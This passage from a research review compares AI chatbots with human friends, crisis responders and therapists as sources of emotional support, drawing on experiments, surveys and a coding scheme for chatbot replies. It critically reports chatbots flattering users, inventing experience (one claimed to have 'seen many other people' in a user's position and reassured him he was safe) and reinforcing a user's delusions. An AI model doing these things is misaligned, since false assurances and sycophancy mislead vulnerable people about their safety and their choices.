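Participants in *Generative Confidants* called AI objective and unbiased without explaining why, though some said it was because AI is not human. A chatbot that has heard only one side of a family quarrel can still judge it badly, even with no stake in the outcome, and training that rewards agreeable replies adds a bias. The chatbots' wording may encourage the belief that they are objective. In the transcripts, one offered "an Objective Evaluation" and another claimed "extreme precision".

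The woman who had ChatGPT play her father shows how much this belief can affect a user's life. She had told it that her father had narcissistic personality disorder, that her mother had borderline personality disorder and that one daughter was the "golden child", and asked what the other child would be. ChatGPT answered that she would be the scapegoat, and later advised contact only in extreme situations. She called this "pure science" and said it had changed her life and freed her from guilt. Keeping her distance may well have been right, since she spoke of violence. But her question had largely implied the answer, and ChatGPT could not check either diagnosis.

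Users can also overrate what a chatbot knows. A man who had cut off an abusive relative feared that the relative would find him. The chatbot replied that it had "seen many other people" in his position, none of whom had been found or harassed. It had no such experience and no way of knowing whether he was safe. A friend would more likely have said "I hope not", which would have been more honest, though less comforting.

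Users can easily misjudge privacy too. Seventeen of the 24 participants felt safer from judgement or gossip with AI, and one thought it unlikely to "spill information to someone without my permission". The chatbot won't pass what she types to her friends, but the company that runs it may store it, a risk that worried six participants.

Most of the participants said they judged the replies for themselves, and half worried about flattery, dependence or isolation. One participant, whom the researchers call April, valued the fact that AI "can't form opinions about you". In the same interview, April said that it tells people what they want to hear and that instant feedback without judgement is "sort of addicting". April still used it every week. Knowing that a chatbot flatters gives only limited protection, because the user still has to notice when a particular compliment is undeserved.

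### Used alongside therapy, or in its place

Many regular users have been in therapy. In the ChatGPT survey, 58% had been in therapy at some point and 13% were in it at the time. Some of the people Siddals interviewed had turned to chatbots because therapy cost too much or was hard to find where they lived, and others because it had not given them the help they wanted. Several used both chatbots and therapy, and one said her therapist tended to agree with Pi but was a little afraid of it.

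Drexel University's *Drexel Study Reveals How People Use AI for Mental Health Support*, a news release on the analysis by Aghakhani and Rezapour, goes further and suggests that "most users" see AI as a supplement to human therapy. The paper does not support this. In its table of results, 83.5% of the posts made no comparison with therapy, 9.6% described AI as complementary and 3.5% as better, which leaves about 3.4% for worse. The text of the paper instead gives counts of 639 posts for worse, 478 for complementary and 163 for better. Among the posts that made a comparison, most treated AI as a supplement according to the table, but half called it worse according to the text. In both sets of figures, few posts described AI as better than therapy.

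In the same analysis, the models labelled each post for whether the AI was helping with something such as coping or reflection, and for whether the user felt supported, understood or safe with it. Aghakhani and Rezapour then measured how strongly each label was associated with the post's tone, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The result was 0.93 for practical help and only 0.12 for the emotional bond. The first figure is unsurprising, since a person who writes that AI helped them cope will almost always sound positive about it. But many users who felt understood by a chatbot were not pleased with it. Posts that combined a strong bond with a negative tone often described dependence, and in one example a user felt bound to a Character.AI bot that was reinforcing their delusions.

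A chatbot might displace religious practice as well as therapy. Huang and colleagues collected posts from religious forums as well as from forums about mental health and companion apps. They report keeping 5,370 of roughly 5,800 posts as relevant. That proportion is hard to believe for general forums about Islam or Christianity, so the study's examples are more useful than its numbers. A Christian user worried about turning to ChatGPT more than to God when prayers seemed to go unanswered. Another person described a grieving friend who had begun talking to ChatGPT occasionally and now spent hours on it every day, late into the night, and skipped their weekend visits to Buddhist centres. The poster thought the conversations were helping for now, and wasn't sure whether to be worried.

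## AI and human replies compared without labels

When people don't know who wrote a supportive reply, they usually rate an AI's above a person's. The interviews with regular users could not show this, because those users knew they were talking to a chatbot. In an experiment, researchers can hide or swap the source labels to separate the effect of the words from the effect of knowing who wrote them.

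### The Bing Chat experiment

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) compared human and AI replies in *AI can help people feel heard*. First, 540 people recruited online described aloud a complicated situation they were dealing with and rated how strongly they felt each of six emotions. The researchers excluded 39, mostly for saying too little. Next, either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, wrote a reply intended to make the speaker feel understood. The researchers matched the length of Bing Chat's replies to the median human reply so that longer replies would not give it an advantage.

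Finally, 456 of the speakers came back to read the reply to their own story. The researchers told some that it came from a person and others that it came from Bing Chat, whatever the truth. Each speaker then rated the reply from 1 to 7. A university statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, has re-run the analysis on the study's public data and gives these averages:

| Rating (1 to 7) | Written by AI | Written by a person | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
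|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.74 | 5.17 | 5.13 | 5.81 |
| Accuracy of the reply | 5.92 | 5.24 | 5.44 | 5.75 |
| Responder understood me | 5.79 | 5.07 | 5.09 | 5.80 |
| Connection to responder | 4.71 | 4.07 | 3.94 | 4.88 |

Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than strangers' replies did, by 0.57 points (a Cohen's d of about 0.4). Labeling a reply as AI made people feel less heard by 0.68 points (d = 0.49), and the drop was about the same whether Bing Chat or a person had written the reply. The two effects nearly cancel, so people who knew their reply came from an AI felt about as heard as people who knew theirs came from a human (d = −0.08, indistinguishable from zero).

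The penalty for the AI label appeared mostly among people who did not already like Bing Chat. According to the regression on the course page, people who felt neutral about it scored the reply 0.90 points lower under the AI label. For people whose opinion of it was two points above neutral, on a scale from −3 to +3, the gap was 0.08 points.

Yin and colleagues also report that AI was better at detecting emotions. Bing Chat and the human writers had each guessed how strongly the speaker felt the six emotions, and the researchers compared the guesses with the speaker's own ratings. For sadness, Bing Chat missed by 1.25 points on average and the human writers by 1.58. Bing Chat was also closer on fear, disgust and happiness, but the difference for surprise could be due to chance, and there was no difference for anger. Across all six emotions, the average miss was about 1.3 points for Bing Chat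 and 1.5 for people, which is a small advantage on a seven-point scale. The list also did not include shame or guilt, which were probably the main emotions the woman from the birthday dinner felt.

People who read an AI-written reply felt a little more hopeful and less distressed afterwards than those who read a human-written one, but whether an AI or a human wrote the reply explained only about 1% of the variation in either feeling. It made no detectable difference to how lonely they felt.

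### Against trained crisis responders

The human writers in that experiment were strangers with no training in support. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared AI with more skilled human writers. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, five about happy events and five about painful ones. For the first two of their four studies, ten people recruited online replied to all ten accounts, and the researchers kept the replies of the five most compassionate writers. For the other two, the writers were five volunteers from the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, trained to support callers in crisis. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each account, and the researchers used all of them.

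Raters read one human and one AI reply to each account, scored both for compassion from 1 to 5, and picked the better one.

| Study | Raters | Human writers | AI's lead, no labels | AI's lead, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | Best five of ten online writers | 0.58 | – |
| 2 | 197 | Best five of ten online writers | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 247 | Five crisis responders | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 58 | Five crisis responders | – | 0.50 |

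Raters preferred GPT-4's reply over the crisis responder's 74% of the time when the replies were unlabeled and 62% of the time when they were labeled. In all four studies, the AI's lead was larger for painful accounts than for happy ones. Raters in the last study also judged how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. The AI's lead was largest for caring, the quality people most often say a machine lacks.

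The first study's effect size, d = 0.73, is based on the spread of the differences between each rater's two scores, so it is not comparable with the 0.4 from the Bing Chat experiment. The ordinary formula gives about 1.0. The side-by-side format may explain some of this larger effect, since each rater saw a plainer reply next to a fuller one.

GPT-4's higher ratings do not show that it is better than crisis responders at their job. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also compared the two groups of human writers, and raters found the crisis responders no more compassionate than ordinary people picked for writing warmly. Either the training adds nothing to compassion, or a single written reply doesn't show the difference. The second seems likelier, since a responder on the phone can ask what happened, notice a change in the caller's voice and judge whether the caller is in danger. The study also included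 only five responders, who may not be typical of crisis responders in general, even though hundreds of raters can measure very precisely how those five write.

The raters here were judging messages addressed to someone else, which may explain why AI replies were still rated higher when correctly labeled, unlike in the Bing Chat experiment. Someone seeking support might mind that no one who cared about them wrote the reply, whereas an onlooker loses nothing.

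### The pooled results

Studies comparing AI and human replies very consistently favour AI. In *AI-Generated Empathy*, Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) reviewed experiments on how people perceive empathy from each. All 19 of the effect sizes they collected favoured AI, according to Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. The average Hedges' g (Cohen's d corrected for small samples) was 0.54, a medium effect. In Howcroft and colleagues' (2025) review of health care studies, 13 of 15 favoured AI.

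If AI and human replies were equally good, 19 independent results would all favor the AI only about once in half a million tries, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the experiments resemble one another, and repeating a design does not remove its weaknesses. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, a 2026 paper in Perspectives on Psychological Science, points out that claims of AI superiority rest on replies to short emotional passages.

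Models from different companies show this advantage. Gueorguieva and colleagues had people with a background in psychology and three AI models reply to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 all scored higher on empathy than the human writers, by similar margins (d between 0.37 and 0.45).

### Why the AI's reply looks like ideal support

Suppose the woman from the birthday dinner had texted three friends instead. One answers the next morning with "oh no, hope you're ok". Another tells her to ring her sister and get it over with. A third describes ruining her own brother's wedding. All three mean well, but the chatbot replies within seconds with a full paragraph entirely about her, as a friend might who was never tired or busy and had no troubles of their own.

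Speed cannot have affected the ratings in the written comparisons, because raters saw only finished replies. Length probably helps, since readers may take a long message as a sign of effort, but AI replies can score higher without being longer. Yin and colleagues had matched the lengths. In the Reddit comparison, the human writers averaged 234 words, while Llama averaged 147 and Qwen 166, and both models still scored higher.

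Outside raters judged that Bing Chat's replies offered more emotional support than the human ones (5.8 against 4.6 out of 7) and less practical support (3.3 against 4.3). In the re-analysis on the course page, the amount of practical support in a reply had essentially no relation to how heard its recipient felt. Emotional support was related to feeling heard, though it explained only about 3% of the variation. So the human writers' mistake was probably that they offered too little comfort, and the advice itself may have done no harm. This gives little support to the explanation from USC (2024), the researchers' university, which credited the AI with refraining from "overwhelming practical suggestions". USC's explanation fits the common complaint that people rush to fix a problem when the other person wants to be heard.

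Chatbots do not generally hold back on advice. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, between 89% and 99% of the AI replies contained advice, a share similar to that of the human replies. Regular users' complaints about premature advice fit these figures better than they fit Bing Chat's restraint.

The clearest difference is that people talk about themselves. None of the AI replies in that first study disclosed a personal experience, compared with 17% of those by the paid human writers. In a second study, Gueorguieva and colleagues took the top-rated Reddit comment of at least 100 words under each post, and 68% of those contained something personal. Such stories can pull attention away from the person who asked for help, but Reddit users voted these comments to the top, so many readers evidently like them. A person who writes "I did that to my brother once, and he's forgotten it"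 gives the woman some evidence that sisters recover from such evenings, which a chatbot can't do because it would have to make the story up.

It is harder for a rater to notice what an AI's reply leaves out. The course page reproduces ten of Bing Chat's replies, and none contains a question. One went to someone who could not decide whether to repair a truck or buy another. It restated the choice, said both options had pros and cons, and expressed hope that the person would find a solution. The truck owner scored it 3.8 out of 7 for feeling heard. Someone whose partner had been badly hurt by a car received sympathy and praise in much the same manner and scored the reply 7. Two cases prove little, but general comfort may plausibly serve people better when they have nothing to decide.

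### Paying people to try harder

Perhaps the human writers did not try very hard. Someone earning a few pounds for an online task has little reason to spend long on a message to a stranger, while a chatbot produces a careful paragraph every time.

Li, Herderich and colleagues tested this with 3,740 participants in *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*. They studied cognitive reappraisal, which means finding another way to see a situation so that it hurts less. A friend might tell the woman that her sister probably remembers the cake better than the remark. GPT-4 outperformed people trained in the technique. Offering people money for better reframings made them spend longer on the task but did not close the gap.

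An earlier version of the paper stated this conclusion in its title, *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*. That seems right for strangers asked to write replies, and it counts against the idea that the human writers did worse because they were lazy. But effort may still matter between people who know each other. A friend could use extra time to draw on what they know about the sister, while a stranger who spends longer because of a bonus still lacks that knowledge.

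GPT-4 apparently outdid people by phrasing its reframings well, and had no clear advantage in fitting them to the person. *Rethinking negative emotional scenarios*, a summary on the website of one of the researchers, reports that raters judged the reframings for effectiveness, specificity, novelty and empathy. GPT-4's were rated higher than the human ones in every experiment on effectiveness, novelty and empathy, but the summary does not list specificity among GPT-4's consistent wins. In a language analysis, reframings that stayed closer in meaning to the situation were rated higher, but GPT-4's were no closer than the human ones. GPT-4 did use more sophisticated language, and people who happened to use the same words as GPT-4 also got higher ratings.

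Li and colleagues also had people share their own troubles in real time with either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 again did better, this time as judged by the people sharing their troubles, so the AI's advantage is not limited to outside raters or invented stories.

### Conversations in which the chatbot seemed less empathetic

By contrast, *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 155 whole text conversations, found that users rated human partners as more empathetic than chatbots, at 5.42 versus 4.04 on a scale from 1 to 7. Online workers chatted with a GPT-based chatbot in 96 of the conversations and with another worker in 59. The chatbots scored higher on conversation quality, however.

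Several features of the study lowered the empathy ratings. The conversations were about news articles, so nobody was asking for comfort. The researchers had told the chatbot to be highly empathetic but to write at most two sentences, which ruled out the long, attentive replies that score well elsewhere. Its messages began with "Bot:", so users could tell it was a chatbot. The question also asked whether the partner had "genuine empathy", and a user could reasonably give a machine a low rating on that whatever it wrote.

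The label may not fully explain the chatbots' lower ratings, though. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same conversations without telling it which partners were chatbots, and it also scored the chatbots lower than the humans (4.10 against 4.98). This is weak support, because GPT-4o's scores barely correlated with the users' own and it could identify the partner somewhat better than chance. Software trained to recognise particular kinds of empathy in text gave a more revealing result, detecting more emotional reactions in the chatbots' messages but more interpretation of the other person's feelings and experiences in the human ones. The reframing study showed a similar split, with the chatbot strong on warm wording but weaker on responding to the particular person.

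The quality result is also limited. Only the 102 chats from 2024 had quality ratings, and 25 of those were between two people. The statistical models compared chatbots with people whom users had found equally empathetic, and the chatbots' lead shrank as perceived empathy rose. Users apparently put up with a cold chatbot more readily than with a cold person. Someone who opens a chatbot for help with emails may be similarly forgiving, and pleasantly surprised by any warmth.

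### What a fair comparison with a friend would need

Almost all the human replies in these experiments came from strangers, most of whom wrote a single message. Live exchanges are an improvement, but most have also been short and anonymous, which makes them a poor substitute for talking to a sister or an old friend on the phone. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people talked for five minutes by text with an AI or with another participant. The human listeners wrote about 15 words per turn and the AI about 57.

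Shi and colleagues note that most participants in earlier studies didn't know the source of the support and couldn't choose it. In their own experiments, the AI's advantage appeared only among people who had chosen AI. Outside the laboratory, people nearly always know whether they are talking to a person or an AI. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that the AI's lead in building closeness also depended on its being labelled as human.

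A fair test would recruit people who have a real problem that week and a friend willing to take part. The researchers would randomly assign each person to the friend or to a chatbot, and let the friend use whatever medium the two normally use. They couldn't hide the source, because participants would recognise their friend within a sentence. Hiding it would also remove part of the support a friend gives, which is knowing that this particular person made the effort.

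The friend would also need the chance to ask questions and use what they already know. If the friend had been at the dinner, they might remember that the sister had been needling her all evening, or that the sister does this every year. The researchers could give some of the chatbots a written account of the family to find out how much of the friend's advantage comes from such knowledge.

Availability needs to be compared separately, because at midnight the choice may be between a chatbot now and a friend in the morning. A study that guarantees a friend will be available would leave out one of the chatbot's strengths. Researchers could record how long each person waited, and keep people who never reached a friend in the friend group.

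The researchers would also need more than ratings from that night. A week later, they could ask whether she had spoken to her sister, whether she still thought the advice was good, and whether she and the friend had become closer. They should ask the friend too, who lost an hour's sleep but might have been glad she called.

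## The repeated pattern in chatbot empathy

Supportive replies from different chatbots are very similar. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared the wording of 3,265 replies from six AI models with 1,290 written by people, and found that most of the AI replies followed one template. They restated the person's problem, said the feelings were understandable, and then gave advice or information. People's replies varied much more.

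In the first of two studies, three models and 27 paid writers with a background in psychology answered the same Reddit posts. In the second, newer versions of those models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3) answered 1,000 posts, and popular Reddit comments served as the human replies.

### Turning a reply into letters

The researchers sorted phrases by what they do for the person reading them, and called each of these functions a tactic. They ended up with ten:

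| Tactic | Letter | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression (the writer's own reaction) | X | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| Validation | V | "You're not overreacting" |
| Paraphrasing | P | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Empowerment (praise or encouragement) | E | "You've got this" |
| Advice | A | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Information | I | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
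| Reappraisal | R | "It wasn't your fault" |
| Self-disclosure | S | "That happened to me too" |
| Assistance (an offer of personal help) | H | "I'm here for you if you want to talk" |
| Questioning | Q | "How are you feeling?" |

The study's template uses only the first seven letters. S, H and Q are stand-ins for the other three tactics.

A phrase could count as only one tactic, but a sentence could contain several. In "I'm really sorry that you've been feeling stuck", the first four words express emotion and the rest is paraphrase. Raters recorded each tactic's letter in order and wrote consecutive repeats only once, so an uninterrupted list of six tips became a single A.

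Three raters independently coded 100 replies from the first study and agreed fairly well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One of them then coded the rest. The second study had too many replies to code by hand, so an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled them.

### How the template works

Gueorguieva and colleagues described the template with a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search text for patterns. The opening is:

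`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

- `^` marks the start of the reply, so the match must begin with the first letter.
- `X?` allows one expression of the writer's emotion, or none.
- `[PV]+` requires at least one paraphrase or validation, and allows any number in any order, such as P, VP or PVPV.
- `[XE]?` allows one emotional expression or one piece of encouragement, or neither.
- `[AIP]+` requires at least one piece of advice, information or paraphrase, again in any order.

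A chatbot might answer the woman from the birthday dinner like this, with the codes added in brackets:

> I'm so sorry (X). It's understandable that (V) you feel awful about snapping at your sister (P). You're a caring person (E). You could send her a short apology in the morning (A). People often find it easier to talk after a night's sleep (I).

The string is XVPEAI. `X?` takes the X, `[PV]+` takes VP, `[XE]?` takes the E and `[AIP]+` takes AI, so the whole reply matches.

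A friend might write this instead:

> I did this to my brother once, and he sulked for a week and then forgot about it (S). You must feel awful (P). Ring her tomorrow (A). Shall I come round first (H)?

This gives SPAH, which fails at the first letter because the pattern must begin with X, P or V. If the friend moved the story about the brother to the end, the string would be PAHS, and the opening would match because it covers only the start of a reply.

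The full template adds four more blocks after the opening: `[VXER]+`, `[AIP]+`, `[VXER]+` and `[AIP]+`. Shorter replies also match if they end after a complete block, as XVPEAI does. PAHS does not match because the offer of help interrupts the pattern.

The full template is less strict than it looks, because `[AIP]` and `[VXER]` together cover seven tactics, and any mixture of them will fit after the opening. A reply matches if it starts by restating or validating and then goes a good while without questions, personal stories or offers of help. It doesn't need to contain advice, because a paraphrase is enough to satisfy `[AIP]+`. Llama 3.3 matched the opening in 88% of its replies, though at most 74% of them contained any advice or information. So the results are better evidence of how chatbots begin their replies, and of what they leave out, than of a fixed cycle of advice and comfort.

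### How many replies matched

| Writer | Matched the opening | Matched the full template | Average share of a matching reply covered by the full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Paid writers | 61% | 40% | 82% |
| **Second study** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88% | 83% | 91% |
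| Qwen3 | 62% | 60% | 81% |
| Reddit commenters | 12% | 6% | 90% |

The researchers derived the template from the first study's replies, so it could have fit those replies too well. The second study is therefore the better test, and the gap between AI and people was just as wide in that study.

About a fifth of the paid writers' replies matched the template's opening but not the full template, so they must have included a question, a personal story or an offer of help. Most Reddit comments, which often included personal stories, did not match even the opening. Replies from the models in the first study contained no personal stories, and only 1% to 11% contained questions.

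The human replies were more diverse because they differed more from one another, not because each one used more tactics. In the first study, the paid writers used about 5.5 different tactics per reply, and the models used between 5.1 and 5.5.

Some of that diversity arises because the GPT-4o replies all come from one model, while the Reddit comments came from many people. A person who has comforted the same friend through several breakups probably has a formula too. But this can't explain why models from three different companies share a template, since three people picked at random would be unlikely to have the same habits.

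The instructions also differed. The researchers asked the paid writers to reply as a close friend and told the models, "You are a peer supporter." A close friend has more reason to offer help or bring up a shared past. The models had a 150-word limit, and the writers had none. The limit probably mattered less, because four of the six models exceeded it on average and asking a question takes only a few words.

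The automatic labelling in the second study made a fair number of mistakes. On the replies from the first study, its agreement with the human labels averaged 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and was only 0.45 for reappraisal. Some of these mistakes would rarely affect the results, such as mistaking validation for paraphrase at the start of a reply, because the two are interchangeable in the pattern.

### Fixed form and lack of enquiry

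People who call chatbot support shallow may mean that it makes the same moves in much the same order whatever the problem, or that the chatbot doesn't find out what it would need to know about the person. Either can occur without the other. A nurse working through a checklist follows a fixed form but learns a great deal about the patient, while the friend with the story about the brother doesn't follow the form and asks nothing about the dinner.

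Beyond the template, there is good evidence that chatbots use similar language whatever the topic. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared advice from four models on 11,565 posts with the highest-scoring human response to each. The models used the language of therapy, such as "boundaries" and "healing", on every topic, including practical ones where people rarely did. People's use of this language varied far more by topic, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of 0.99, compared with 0.39 for the models.

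Giving a model better material also seems to do little to change the form of its replies. *One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 85 questions from a forum for people caring for relatives with dementia. The answers came from other carers, physicians, ChatGPT and CareGPT, a version of GPT-4 that could draw on the forum's past discussions. The carers told stories from their own lives and covered a wide range of subjects, including money, legal problems and daily care. ChatGPT was polite, organised and long-winded, and kept mostly to advice. CareGPT sounded almost the same as ChatGPT, despite its access to the carers' conversations.

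The replies followed a fixed form, but their content varied because the models nearly always paraphrased the person's situation. Gueorguieva and colleagues call the replies "clichéd" but say they are not like an automated voicemail message.

But a paraphrase can only use what the person has already typed. A chatbot that repeats people's words carefully but asks no questions would send the same sort of reply to a woman who had put up with her sister's digs all evening and to one who snaps at her sister every year.

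Chatbots may offer many suggestions partly because they lack details about the person's situation. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), AI replies to people who had experienced verbal harassment contained 5.6 coping strategies on average, compared with 1.3 in human replies. One of five or six suggestions is likely to suit the reader, but the reader has to work out which.

### What therapists ask

Therapists ask more questions and give less advice than chatbots. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) had 17 licensed therapists reply by text to two invented clients. One client was caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents. The other described depression and social anxiety, and later suicidal thoughts. The researchers sent the same messages to chatbots, including ChatGPT and two companion apps, and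 recorded the techniques used in each reply.

| Average use across both conversations | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the client to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Making a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaching about psychology | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirming something positive | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassuring | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Total words | 393 | 1,415 |

The clients' messages followed a script and stayed the same regardless of the replies. Therapists kept asking questions even though they never got a real answer. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots ask few questions in experiments only because nobody will answer.

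The therapists praised the chatbots' replies for validating the client and reflecting feelings back. One said that the start of a ChatGPT reply was "very similar to what I think therapists would say". They liked the advice much less. Another therapist said of ChatGPT's tips on relaxing and eating properly, "It's just so generic. I would never say that." Several pointed out that the chatbots had almost no information about the client's family or culture. For example, explaining the girlfriend's good qualities to the parents might be useless in a family where nobody argues with the father.

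Therapy is a demanding standard for judging a general chatbot. Most therapists in the study saw therapy as "inquiry rather than advice" and wanted clients to reach their own conclusions. But someone who wants help wording an apology may reasonably prefer a suggestion to a question about what the apology means to them. The more serious complaint is that chatbots give advice before they know enough for it to fit.

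Instructing a chatbot to behave like a therapist does not fully remove the difference between their replies. In *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the transcripts of 154 counselling sessions and had it write the therapist's next turn at each point. Motivational interviewing helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. The instructions described its core skills, which include asking open questions, but the model's turns were still much longer than the therapists'. Where the two differed most, the therapists tended to ask a direct follow-up question or move the session along, while the model often offered empathy and reflected the client's words first.

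### Whether a formula can still comfort

None of this shows that the template is bad for people. Much human comfort is also formulaic, and bereaved people don't usually mind receiving several cards that say "thinking of you". The paid writers with a background in psychology matched the full template far more often than the Reddit commenters did. Such training may teach people to restate and validate before they advise, though the researchers could not rule out that a few of the writers had used AI.

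Readers also like these replies, as the blind ratings showed. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, 830 people generally rated ChatGPT's replies to couple-therapy scenarios above those of 13 therapists on key principles of therapy. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models have learned a template that works, and that people could learn from it. This is plausible, but their comparison does not show that the template causes the high ratings. Models also write fluently and rarely say anything clumsy, which could explain the ratings too. A better test would be whether people's replies score higher when they follow the template.

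In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both users and therapists rated AI answers as more supportive than therapists' answers, but the users still preferred human therapists.

The formula is probably most comforting the first few times someone reads it. In the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, each rater saw only four to eight replies, to different posts and from a mixture of human and AI writers, so nobody could have grown tired of the pattern. The researchers expect people to notice it after repeated use, which fits regular users' complaints that chatbots were repetitive.

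Comfort may be all that someone needs after one bad evening. But if the same quarrel happens every year, a chatbot can soothe the person each time without addressing the cause. Its failure to ask questions then matters more than the fact that its replies follow a familiar pattern.

### What happens over a longer conversation

Single replies may understate how often chatbots ask questions, because a chatbot could comfort first and ask later. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 322 conversations in which people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. The chatbots asked questions in 25% to 34% of their turns, far more often than the models had in the single replies. Human supporters in 50 other conversations asked questions in 42% of their turns, so the gap is smaller than the single replies suggest. The chatbots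 still gave advice in 64% to 89% of their turns.

The chatbots also repeated themselves. Zhan and colleagues calculated how likely a tactic was to appear in a turn if it had appeared in the turn before:

stickiness = P(tactic in this turn | tactic in the previous turn)

When a turn used a tactic, the next turn used it again with a probability of between 0.50 and 0.56 for the chatbots and 0.27 for people. Length accounts for some of the difference. The human supporters wrote about 21 words and used only two tactics per turn. If a longer turn contains five of the ten tactics, about half of the previous turn's tactics will reappear by chance. But the researchers also measured how often a tactic appeared when the previous turn had not used it. Whether the previous turn had used the tactic made little difference for people and a large difference for the chatbots, so length is unlikely to be the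 whole explanation.

People who write support messages to each other usually do one thing at a time. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) counted the strategies in 15,325 messages from supporters in typed chats between people, and 82% used only one. A friend who writes "Oh no, what happened?" and then waits will base the next message on the answer, whereas a chatbot that sympathises, explains and advises in one turn gives the other person no chance to correct it first.

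The repetition may put users off. In Zhan and colleagues' study, people were less willing to talk to the chatbot again when it repeated its tactics more, but the correlation was modest (−0.29) and doesn't show that the repetition was the cause.

### Newer models and other instructions

Companies have since replaced all the models in these two studies of tactics. The best evidence on a 2026 model comes from *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 8,930 replies by GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts. The replies used familiar tactics. Each of three soothing behaviours, such as validating feelings or affirming the person's worth, appeared in 80% to 93% of the replies, and each of three behaviours that offer another view of the situation appeared in 68% to 85%. The scoring did not record the order of these behaviours or count questions, so it can't show whether GPT-5.6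 follows the old template or asks more questions than earlier models.

Chi and colleagues also showed that a short instruction changes the kind of support GPT-5.6 gives. When told to answer as a close friend, it soothed more than it did by default, offered fewer new perspectives and agreed more with the writer's account. When told to answer as a therapist, it also soothed more, but it offered more new perspectives and agreed less. Readers rated the default, friend and therapist versions about equally helpful (2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). People who judge replies by how helpful they seem may therefore miss these differences.

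Recent models differ in how they reply. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes a test in Chinese in which a wife says her husband came home late to their anniversary dinner without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings and then listed solutions. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, responded to the detail about the colleague's wife and named the hurt it caused. It also asked whether forcing a smile through dinner had felt like having something stuck in her chest. This reply is more personal than the usual template, though its question mostly gives her a description of her feelings to agree with.

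Newer models also struggle when the person is difficult to help. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026), GPT-5.4's empathy score fell by 38% and its helpfulness score by 58% in conversations with such people. The older GPT-4o scored lower still on both, so there has been some progress.

Chatbots' failure to ask questions is not inherent to the technology. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *SocialSim*, gave GPT-4 examples of good support and had it reason about the person's situation before each reply. In the dialogues it wrote, the supporter typically asked several questions before suggesting anything. But GPT-4 wrote both sides of the conversation, so it never had to respond to an answer it had not written itself.

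Training can change the habit too. Zhan and colleagues trained two small models with one reward for supportive replies and another for varying their tactics from turn to turn. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models' scores for encouraging the person to say more rose from about 1.6 to more than 4.8, and their scores for unwanted advice fell by 40% to 45%. The reward for supportive replies, which came from a model trained on preferences about counselling, produced most of the increase in encouragement on its own. This suggests that chatbots ask little partly because of what their makers reward. The researchers tested each reply separately, within an existing conversation between two people, so the models never had to use an answer to their own questions.

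## The same reply labelled as human or as AI

A supportive reply comforts people less when they believe an AI wrote it, even if every word is the same. This drop in perceived empathy is the AI label penalty. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, the penalty almost cancelled the advantage the AI replies gained from their wording.

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, became interested in the subject because of Koko, a free online service where strangers support one another. Koko had let its users write messages with help from GPT-3. According to *Psychology department colloquium* (The Justice, 2026), an account of one of Perry's lectures, Koko removed the feature after a controversy, though its chief executive said that these messages had received higher ratings than purely human ones. Perry concluded that psychologists did not really know what people value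 in human empathy.

### How much the label takes away

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li, Perry and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, and only whether it was labelled as human or AI varied.

In the first study, the researchers told each of about 725 people that they were paired with either an AI or another participant. Each person described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds while their partner supposedly wrote, and then read a reply. People who thought a person had written the reply rated it as more empathetic (d = 0.34). If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone in the "human" group would give a higher rating than someone in the "AI" group about 60% of the time. The gap was a little wider (d = 0.43) for questions about mutual warmth, mutual trust and feeling uplifted together.

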